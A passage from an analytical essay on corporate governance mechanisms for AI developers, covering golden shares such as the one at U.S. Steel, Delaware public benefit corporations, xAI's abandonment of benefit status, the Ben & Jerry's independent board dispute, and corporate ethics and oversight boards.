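A veto can also change decisions that it does not cover. Suppose a company is considering building a $100 million mill. If demand is strong, the mill will bring in $260 million. If demand is weak, which is equally likely, the company will close it and sell the equipment for $20 million. On average it gets back $140 million, so it builds. Now suppose a minister can forbid the closure, and running the mill in a weak market would lose $80 million. The average falls to $90 million, so the company doesn't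 build, and the veto that protects jobs at existing mills has prevented new ones from being created.

### U.S. Steel

The American government had rarely used golden shares before 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Donald Trump had at first vowed to block the sale. He approved it after Nippon promised more investment and gave the government a single share with no financial value. Several sources describe its terms: Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), S&P Global (2025), Newsio's *Trump Now Wields Sweeping Veto Power Over U.S. Steel* (2025) and a summary by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in Fortune (2025). The government appoints one director, and without its consent U.S. Steel cannot:

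- close, idle or sell its plant at Granite City, Illinois, before June 2027 or any other plant before June 2035, except for temporary shutdowns
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- reduce or delay about $11 billion of promised investment
- cut employees' base pay through 2030
- buy a competing American business
- make major changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel, with some exceptions
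- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad

The vetoes could discourage the company from building new mills. The promised investment, due by the end of 2028, partly solves this problem because the company can't respond to the vetoes by spending less. U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, said in Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) that the deadline gave him more certainty than he had when the company was listed.

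The powers belong to Trump by name. While he is president, he or someone he designates must give written consent, and under any other president the Treasury and Commerce departments take over. The wording doesn't support the White House's statement to the Associated Press that the share belongs to whoever is president. David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers union, complained that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". Trump's *Letter of November 20, 2025* passed the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and made David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, the government's director. Unless Trump decides otherwise, both keep these roles as long as they work for the government.

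Lawyers who handle foreign takeovers thought the arrangement was less new than it looked. The government often requires foreign buyers to accept an approved director or keep operations in the country, and David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that the golden share did much the same thing in a different way. He had not seen the government demand investment before, though. The charter also bars anyone connected to Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace U.S. Steel's chief executive, from acting for Trump. The share was meant to protect national security, but this rule also gives the company's managers some protection from a hostile investor.

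The only known test of the veto came three months after the sale. U.S. Steel had planned to stop processing steel slabs at Granite City in November 2025, but dropped the plan. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had used his power to stop the shutdown. In *USS to continue production at Granite City after 'golden share' pressure* (Cowden, 2025), the company said only that it had wanted flexibility and was pleased to have found a solution. The United Steelworkers (2025) credited the reversal to its own lobbying of politicians and a planned rally.

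In January 2026 Burritt denied that Trump had vetoed anything at Granite City, though he agreed that closing a plant would need approval (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In June, when a reporter asked whether the government had used the share or influenced the company through it, Lutnick replied, "A little bit" (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). He indicated that no formal veto had been necessary and described officials "just chatting" with the company when it considered cuts.

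These accounts are compatible if officials threatened a veto and the company gave in before they issued one. If so, the most important decisions happen in phone calls that leave no record for voters or judges to examine. The companies also have not published the full security agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it limits the president's grounds for refusing.

The veto gave U.S. Steel's workers less protection than the list suggests. It doesn't stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main fears, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Labour experts told Portside that the share could strengthen the union in pay talks, but that it also left jobs more exposed to politics and might make the company warier of raising wages. The union later reached a tentative contract that includes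 $4.5 billion of investment at unionized plants, which it said gave workers more security than the government's agreement alone (WPXI, *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract*, 2026).

On the three tests, the U.S. Steel share does best on room for judgment, since the president can ignore Nippon's profits. The president is also accountable to voters, but they choose a president for many reasons, and hardly anyone outside Illinois and Pennsylvania will base their vote on what happens to a steel plant. The share does worst on competence. Trade and legal officials can probably tell whether a plant is open, but deciding whether to release an AI model takes much more technical knowledge.

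### Small Chinese stakes

The Chinese government uses a more intrusive version. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of the social media company Weibo and the retailer Alibaba. These shares come with special voting power and vetoes, according to Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an editorial hostile to government ownership. ByteDance has said that its Chinese licences required the arrangement and that it has no effect outside China.

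A director sees plans before the company carries them out, so this design probably gives the state better information than a ministry veto would. But the director answers to a ruling party that wants to control what people read and say online, so access that could help an official spot dangerous products also helps the director censor lawful ones. Chinese voters cannot remove the people who appointed him.

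Democracies have also become keener on golden shares. Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) cites recent American, British and French takeovers, and reports that Indonesia might demand a golden share in a merger of the ride-hailing companies Grab and Gojek to protect customers' data.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The following month, Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* described early talks in which OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that every leading developer give 5% of its shares to a public fund. The plan would probably need an act of Congress. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $43 billion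 at the time, by the figures in SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

Altman's proposal is almost the reverse of a golden share, because the public would get cash-flow rights but, as far as anyone has reported, no vetoes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a 50% share and seats on the boards, according to Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, prefers small stakes without votes, which he thinks would make the public trust AI companies more. The Hindustan Times editorial predicts that any stake would lead to political interference, and points out that the French government used its Renault shares to prevent plant closures.

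A purely financial stake could make the government a worse judge of safety. The administration already has considerable influence over releases. Engadget reports that it ordered Anthropic to temporarily block access to its Mythos and Fable models, and had OpenAI limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration approved. An official who can delay a model is less independent if the delay also costs the government's fund money, much as a director is less independent if they hold stock options.

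Those orders also make it less clear why a government would need a golden share in an AI company. Oxera argued that regulation by an arm's-length authority is often more transparent and less restrictive. Regulation can also bind every developer at once, whereas a veto at one company might only move customers to a less careful rival. The best argument for a golden share is that it is harder to undo, unless the president holds it. A new president can withdraw an order in a day, but a charter that requires the holder's consent stays in force until the holder agrees to change it.

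Giving the share to a public body outside the government would avoid this. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a purpose trust could hold a golden share in an AI developer. The trust would be run by a committee that is either a representative sample of the public, picked by lot, or elected by stakeholders. This share could outvote all the others, so it would be much stronger than a list of vetoes. Anthropic's trust holds a comparable special share, but its trustees choose their own successors.

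People picked by lot have no election to win and no party to please, so they are freer than a minister to use their own judgment. They would know little about AI at first. Gillette and colleagues' experiments suggest that this need not prevent good decisions, but a committee facing engineers who are unsure themselves would need its own testers. Accountability would be harder to arrange because nobody could vote the members out. The main safeguard would be short terms, which would also remove members soon after they had learned enough to be useful.

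Seger and colleagues mention a compromise in which a panel of ordinary citizens elects an oversight board from nominees put forward by, for example, state governors. The nominees could be experts, and the panel could refuse to re-elect board members. Whoever chose the nominees would have much of the power, and governors would bring their own interests in jobs, taxes and data centres to the choice.

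## Public benefit corporations

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. A PBC's stockholders still choose its directors, and unlike a golden share, the form gives no one outside the company the power to refuse a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs with a foundation or a trust above them, so it is useful to know what the form does on its own.

### What Delaware requires

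A PBC's charter has to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than stockholders qualifies, including an artistic or religious one. Anthropic chose the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Delaware Code requires the board to balance this benefit with the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects.

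The same statute makes it very hard to show that a board has failed to do so. A decision only has to be informed, disinterested and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. That last test rules out little except "waste", roughly a deal so one-sided that nobody sensible would make it. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, quote a Delaware judge who described waste by disinterested business people as "possibly non-existent".

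The requirement that directors be "disinterested" is also weaker than it sounds. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest unless it would at an ordinary company, so a director with a large shareholding can normally vote on whether to delay a profitable product. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the competing interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Charters commonly excuse directors from damages for less serious breaches, so a director who lost a case over that failure would probably owe none.

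At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well it met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. For example, an AI company's board could set a target of fifty safety papers and truthfully report beating it, even if the company released a badly tested model that same year.

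In an early count cited by Dorff and colleagues, J. Haskell Murray found that only 8% of the benefit corporations in his four-state sample had produced the required report. State officials were not enforcing the requirement.

Giving up PBC status has also become easier. Becoming a PBC originally required approval from 90% of the shares, and from 2015 becoming or ceasing to be one required two-thirds. In 2020 Delaware cut both thresholds to a simple majority. It also abolished dissenting stockholders' right to have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out, a right that had made conversion expensive. These changes encouraged companies to try the form. The law professors Fisch and Solomon argue that the changes also cast doubt on its value, because shareholders can now abandon it more easily.

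### Balancing without weights

The statute requires directors to balance competing interests but sets no weights for them. Hart and Zingales use λ for the weight that someone gives to harm suffered by others. Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million by releasing a product, and the expected harm to outsiders is $2 billion. A board with a λ of 0.1 counts the harm as $200 million and releases the product, while a board with a λ of 0.5 counts it as $1 billion and holds the product back. Both boards have balanced the interests, and both decisions would probably survive in court if the directors had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. The law therefore permits a board to put the public first but also permits it to give the public very little weight.

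People who lose out when a board balances competing interests can't sue over its choice, since directors owe no duty to people merely because they stand to gain from the public benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. Someone injured by a product may still have an ordinary claim against the company, but not a claim that its board balanced those interests badly. The statute also doesn't give any public official the job of overseeing these companies in the way that attorneys general oversee charities.

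That leaves stockholders, who can pool their shares to reach the ownership threshold for suing. A few campaigners with $2 million of stock could in theory take a listed AI company to court for neglecting safety. Most stockholders have little reason to join them, since winning might reduce the company's earnings.

### When someone wants to buy the company

A PBC differs most clearly from an ordinary company when the board sells control. Under Delaware's Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Judges also examine such sales more closely than everyday business decisions.

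Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the point with Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter in an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers said Twitter was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the public against the price.

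Gadinis probably overstates how far the law compelled Twitter's board to sell. An ordinary board can sometimes refuse to sell if it believes the company will be worth more in the long run, and it can use a poison pill to delay the bidder. But it can't turn down the best price merely because the buyer would be bad for the public. Suppose an AI company has decided to sell. One bidder offers $54 a share and plans to close the safety team, while another offers $50 and promises to keep it. An ordinary board would struggle to justify accepting the lower bid unless it could show some benefit to stockholders, whereas a PBC's board could accept it openly for the public's sake.

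In July 2026 a Delaware court confirmed that PBC directors have this freedom. No court had directly addressed the duties of PBC directors before then, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Simmerman advised Anthropic on its trust.

Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the case, which concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower was short of cash. Two funds that had already lent it about $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock offered more money in return for the right to turn their loans into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Converting the loans would raise the funds' stake to about 85%. A committee of three independent directors looked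 for better offers and then approved the deal, which also let the funds appoint most of the board.

Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He held that a duty to get the best price cannot coexist with a duty to balance three sets of interests, and that the statute protected the committee. The plaintiffs had accepted that the committee's members were independent. They complained only about money and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about students or the company's mission.

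Cook therefore didn't have to decide whether the committee had balanced the competing interests well, and Cooley notes that the record did not positively show that it had. Cook also left open whether courts should look harder at a PBC's sale than at its other decisions. The first ruling on the balancing duty came in a suit by investors who wanted more money, and it protected directors who had handed control to lenders. The ruling legally protects a public-spirited board, but it also protects a board that accepts a low price for worse reasons.

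Directors' freedom to refuse a bid also lasts only while they keep their seats, and unhappy stockholders can vote to replace them. A bidder who gets 51% of the votes can now end the company's PBC status, which took two-thirds before 2020. PBC status alone is therefore a weak defence against Hart and Zingales's amoral drift, in which a buyer takes over a clean company to run it dirtily.

### Who adopts the form and who pays for it

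More than 6,000 PBCs had registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, according to *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026). They make up about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. New registrations peaked at about 700 in 2020 and fell to roughly 400 by 2023.

Profit-seeking investors fund PBCs even though the directors may spend profits on other people. Dorff and colleagues studied 295 Delaware PBCs that raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 rounds between 2013 and 2019, much of it from ordinary venture capital firms. Nine of the ten investors whose rounds had the largest total value were conventional profit-seekers, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. Investors seemed somewhat cautious, though. The median round was $2 million for a PBC and $2.9 million for other startups with the same investors. In later-stage rounds, the figures were $5 million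 and $21 million.

Critics suspect "purpose washing", in which a company adopts the form to impress customers while pursuing profit as usual. Dorff and colleagues found some support for this, since PBCs that sell to consumers raised an average of about $13.7 million, against $6.6 million for the others. But the insurer Lemonade alone raised $480 million. It presumably belongs in the consumer group, and leaving it out cuts that group's average to about $8.7 million, which removes most of the gap.

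Chen and Mezzanotti had more data and found investors more receptive to PBCs. Among startups formed between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other Delaware startups. The gap may exist because the best startups chose the form and investors tolerated it. To check, Chen and Mezzanotti looked at 372 companies that both converted to PBC status and raised venture capital. Nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when the investors could usually have blocked the conversion.

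Investors' values seem to explain part of the enthusiasm. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after raising a fund with social aims. When American states restricted public pension funds to considering only financial returns, the share of local startups that incorporated as PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%. This is fairly good evidence that the form helps like-minded founders and investors find each other. It also suggests that support for the mission can weaken when politics or fashion changes, as it may have after 2020.

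None of this measures what the boards decided. Investors may fund PBCs because they share the mission, or because they expect the PBC status to cost them nothing. Chen and Mezzanotti note that the law doesn't guarantee a PBC will behave differently from any other company.

### Listed PBCs

Lemonade, the software company Veeva and the eyewear company Warby Parker are listed PBCs. Veeva listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, with its stockholders' approval. When PBCs began to list, ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism* recalled that many people had assumed stock market investors would shun the form.

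Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, examined the charters of all nineteen PBCs that had listed by the end of 2023, excluding those that listed by merging with a shell company. He matched each with twenty ordinary companies of similar size. Only four of the nineteen required more than a simple majority to end PBC status or change the stated benefit, an obvious way for a company to bind itself to its mission. Of the other fifteen, thirteen had such a requirement for other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write one. Nine had dual-class shares, which protect the mission for as long as the founders care about it.

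The PBC statute does not require directors to know anything about the public benefit they are supposed to weigh. Dammann found no significant difference between PBCs and ordinary companies in environmental, social and governance ratings, or in characteristics of their directors such as age. But nineteen companies are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the group is also too small and varied to show whether the form helps or hurts share prices.

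These companies have mostly chosen benefits that fit easily with their business. Warby Parker donates a pair of glasses for every pair it sells, but the donated glasses are cheaper models. It was already doing this when Dorff and colleagues described it as a company that was not a PBC, so the legal form can't have caused the donations. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". An insurer that gives some revenue to charity has not faced the kind of test an AI developer faces when deciding whether to withhold its best model.

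### How xAI dropped the form

Elon Musk's AI company xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada had stricter reporting rules than Delaware. The state required an outsider to assess the company's performance every year and the company to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

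xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites a CNBC report based on state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a PBC, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named it as an example when explaining why OpenAI would become one. Customers, employees and regulators can't hold a company to a commitment if they don't know whether the commitment still exists.

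SpaceX, which is not a PBC, later absorbed xAI. Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk about his own for-profit companies, he answered that "there's nothing wrong with having a for-profit organization". His complaint was that OpenAI had started as a charity. That position is consistent, but it implies that a benefit corporation's owners may withdraw its promise at will, which is roughly what the law allows.

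xAI's case shows that stricter reporting rules achieve little if a company can escape them by giving up public benefit status. But xAI is one company under a dominant founder, so its case can't show how often this will happen. Dropping the status would be harder at a company with many stockholders who care about the mission, or at one where a guardian has to consent.

### What its defenders claim

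Defenders of the form answer that it was never meant to police directors by itself. Chen and Mezzanotti say it should be compared with an ordinary corporation, not with a perfect commitment. The PBC removes a legal obstacle that a founder faces in an ordinary corporation when trying to put some public good ahead of profit. *A Strong First Step* (2026) similarly argues that boards that take the duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profits.

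The value of the PBC form depends on how much ordinary corporate law restricts directors. Courts seldom second-guess ordinary boards, and a director who wants to delay a risky product can nearly always argue that an accident would hurt the company in the long run. Some legal scholars therefore think the ordinary form already gives directors enough latitude. The PBC form matters most when that argument fails, either because the harm would fall entirely on outsiders or because a buyer is offering more than the company could earn by being cautious. Such cases may be rare, but they are when a board most needs permission to give up money.

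Companies can also add other commitments to PBC status. Anthropic said its PBC status gave it "legal latitude" but judged that insufficient, so it added its trust. OpenAI accepted terms that require "primacy for safety and security", according to Delaware's attorney general in Delaware News.

Dammann opposes tightening the law for now because companies are still experimenting, and those with more experienced law firms wrote stronger commitments into their charters, so practice may improve by itself. Waiting is reasonable for companies that sell eggs or glasses but harder to defend for AI developers, because a dangerous release could be the first serious test of the balancing duty. Requiring a large majority to end an AI company's PBC status would be a modest change, since most of the listed PBCs that Dammann studied already require one to change other parts of their charters.

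## Independent boards created by contract or company policy

A company can also promise a board independence without giving anyone shares to back it up. The consumer goods group Unilever did this by contract when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, as did Google by announcement when it set up an AI ethics council in 2019. In such arrangements, the company usually still controls the staff, money and information the board needs.

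### The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement

Ben & Jerry's, founded in 1978, became known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to keep an independent board to look after its social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) sets out the terms.

Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and decided where the company's charitable donations went. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably considered inconsistent with the "essential integrity" of the brand.

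Unilever kept every other power. It appointed the chief executive, who managed all the employees, and it controlled the company's finances and operations. Under the agreement, the mission's objectives could change only in ways consistent with the company's "historical social mission", which the articles of incorporation described as progressive and "nonpartisan".

For two decades, Ben & Jerry's independent directors and the company's owner, Unilever, kept their arguments private. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open as a result. If so, they won a decision that cost their owner money, which few independent boards can show they have done. At several points they also considered suing Unilever.

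### The Israeli licence

Since the late 1980s the businessman Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel. He also sold it in Israeli settlements in the territories Israel captured in 1967, and from about 2014 activists pressed the board to stop this. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan how to end sales in the settlements. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers based on where they live.

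On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Without the board's approval, the chief executive had added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". He controlled the website, so the directors could only send their own statement to NBC News.

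The State Department and several senators criticised the decision, at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Hebrew and Arabic branding and everything else he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely. The independent directors sued in July, after the transfer had closed.

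They settled that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy from Palestinian almond farmers, and the two sides later set the purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years. But Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator ruled that its first refusal was reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding the donations and blocking social media posts about the war in Gaza. Unilever denied the accusations.

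### A new owner

When Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees by late January 2026. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board* (2026) reports that Magnum also alleged serious misconduct by Mittal, and quotes Cohen accusing the company of "actually destroying" the social mission.

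In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed large parts of the directors' lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Claims about who controls the company and about some payments survived. Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). The new directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026). Cohen argues that the company appointed them improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments follow the merger agreement.

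Magnum countersued in September. News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture* reports its allegations that Mittal abused colleagues, put friends on the board and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the claims an attempt to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights, and she has sued for defamation. The court has not ruled on the dispute. If the allegations are true, the other independent directors failed to deal with a bad chair, and the agreement gave nobody else a clear right to do so. If they are false, an owner has found a way to remove directors it had promised not to remove.

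By late October the board had five independent members again, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. The founders were exploring a sale of Ben & Jerry's to its employees, but Magnum, which would have to agree, says the brand is not for sale.

### Fried and Reiter's argument

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, use this history to warn against what they call investor-overriding, self-appointed mission guardians. Most critics expect these guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its founders and staff want their shares to rise. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, because investors can't remove them and nobody can write a pay contract that rewards them for serving a goal as vague as benefiting society. Guardians may therefore both harm investors and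 bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

They count only three companies that have had guardians whose mission sharply conflicted with investors' interests from the beginning: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Bosch because it has no outside investors of the usual kind, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the trust and the foundation that control them need profits to pay for their good works. In their view, OpenAI's nonprofit board also caused double trouble when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, while Anthropic has avoided it so far, perhaps because a large enough majority of its stockholders can end its trust. They predict that few companies will choose fully protected guardians in future. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried calling the Ben & Jerry's terms "an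 ill-considered arrangement".

The paper's point that an independent board can do too much is useful, because much of the discussion about AI companies assumes that the only danger is a board too timid to act. Nothing in the Ben & Jerry's agreement made its directors good at predicting how Unilever, Zinger or American states would react. But the paper's evidence is weaker than its confident tone suggests.

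Three companies is a very small sample, and only two of them had guardians whom investors could not remove. If one in four such arrangements failed, both would fail about 6% of the time, so the record is compatible with a failure rate well below what "spectacular failure" suggests. The two boards had also governed for a combined total of about 25 years before their crises, 21 of them at Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this long period without a crisis, but they have no comparison group. Ordinary boards sometimes fail investors badly too. Boeing's stockholders could vote out its directors, yet the company lost billions of dollars under them. To know whether guardians make disasters more likely, a researcher would need the rate of comparable disasters at similar companies without guardians.

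Unilever's losses are hard to attribute to the board. Fried and Reiter write that the company lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period around the announcement, but they note that it published disappointing results at about the same time. The Business Insider article they cite for the fall, published three days after the announcement, attributed it to rising commodity prices. Gioino's figure of $20 billion to $26 billion covers several months, during which Unilever also made an unpopular and unsuccessful attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The chief executive left after that failure and the arrival of an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, who had told him to end the boycott.

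The states' divestment drew a lot of attention but was small. Gioino puts it at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion, and other investors bought what the pension funds sold. The board surely cost Unilever something in lawsuits, legal fees and executives' time, but nobody has measured that cost separately. Nguyen and Nielsen's method, which compares share price movements with the whole market's, would help only if the boycott had been the main news that week.

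Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. His involvement doesn't make the argument wrong, but other researchers should check the history against the court records.

### Did the directors defeat their own mission?

Fried and Reiter are right that Zinger ended up with a permanent right instead of a licence that could expire. Whether this is "the opposite" of the mission depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the board had done nothing, Zinger would presumably have renewed the licence and kept selling in the settlements under the full Ben & Jerry's name, whereas sales there now continue without the English trademarks. On paper, the directors also won several million dollars for causes they supported. But all of them had lost their seats by early 2026, which probably did more damage to the mission than the outcome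 in Israel.

Who defeated the mission is also debatable. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames a parent company's unchecked power over a wholly owned subsidiary and calls for the parent to owe the subsidiary duties similar to fiduciary ones. This suggests the board had too little protection, whereas Fried and Reiter think it had too much.

The agreement's division of powers looks like a better explanation than either. The board could start a dispute by making an announcement, but it couldn't find a new licensee, control the website or stop a transfer before it closed. Unilever could do all of those things but couldn't dismiss the directors. Each side could therefore hurt the other, but neither could settle the dispute except in court, which took years. A board with the power to appoint the chief executive would have avoided this problem, although it would have had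 others.

The mission's wording made the dispute worse. The governing documents listed 11 priorities, including sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. Fried and Reiter argue that a boycott in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was outside this historical mission and hardly nonpartisan, while the board thought it was squarely within its responsibility. The two sides disagree over a fairly specific list, and a mission to make AI benefit humanity gives directors far more to disagree about.

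Fried and Reiter also think guardians at only one or two AI developers would do the public little good, because rivals would take up the projects the guardians reject.

### Ethics boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon

Technology companies have mostly created weaker boards, which advise managers and exist for as long as managers want them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reviews several. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and closed it about a week later, after many employees objected to some of the members, especially the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council closed before it could give any advice, so it provides little evidence about whether outsiders advise well. It does show that a company can easily abolish such a board, and that a board meant to represent the public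 needs a selection method that people accept before the members are named.

The AI laboratory DeepMind sought a much stronger arrangement. After Google bought it in 2014, its founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that a single company would not control the most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. The founders had little to bargain with because Google already owned the company, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's got their terms in writing before they sold. DeepMind kept an internal review committee, which Schuett and colleagues credit with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

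Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board for about three years. In June 2022, without consulting the board, the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations seem to have influenced the company more than advice would have, but members can use that kind of pressure only once. Axon's replacement council advises on a limited number of products, with a focus on racial equity.

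Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could review model releases, commission outside audits or receive complaints from whistleblowers. They think it would reduce risk more if its decisions were binding, its members had the relevant expertise and it reported directly to the board of directors. They also warn that it could do harm if other teams assess risks less carefully because they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes. A part-time board that can only skim those assessments would then leave the company less safe than before.

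### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone furthest in voluntarily giving a board power. Its Oversight Board of outside experts began choosing cases in October 2020. Users or the company can bring it disputes over posts. The Board decides whether each post stays up, and Meta has committed to obeying. In September 2026, for example, the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake video of a British local politician that the company had left up (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). The Board also makes recommendations about Meta's rules, which Meta may reject but must answer within 60 days.

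The Oversight Board's money sits in an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take back what it has given when it dislikes a ruling. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists commitments that total at least $383 million: $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022, at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024, and now another $13 million. But Meta still decides what to give next. If the 2024 money was meant to last through 2027, the latest $13 million has to pay for 2028, and the Board will have less than half its earlier yearly income.

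The usual measure of the Oversight Board's influence is the share of its recommendations that Meta has implemented. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* puts this at 75% of more than 300. Its earlier *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives 74% of 317, but that includes recommendations still in progress and those Meta says it was already carrying out, so the share that changed what Meta did is smaller, by an amount the total doesn't show. The Board asks Meta for proof before counting a recommendation as implemented, which is better than taking the company's word. But a simple percentage gives a clearer notification to users the same weight as a rewritten policy on political speech.

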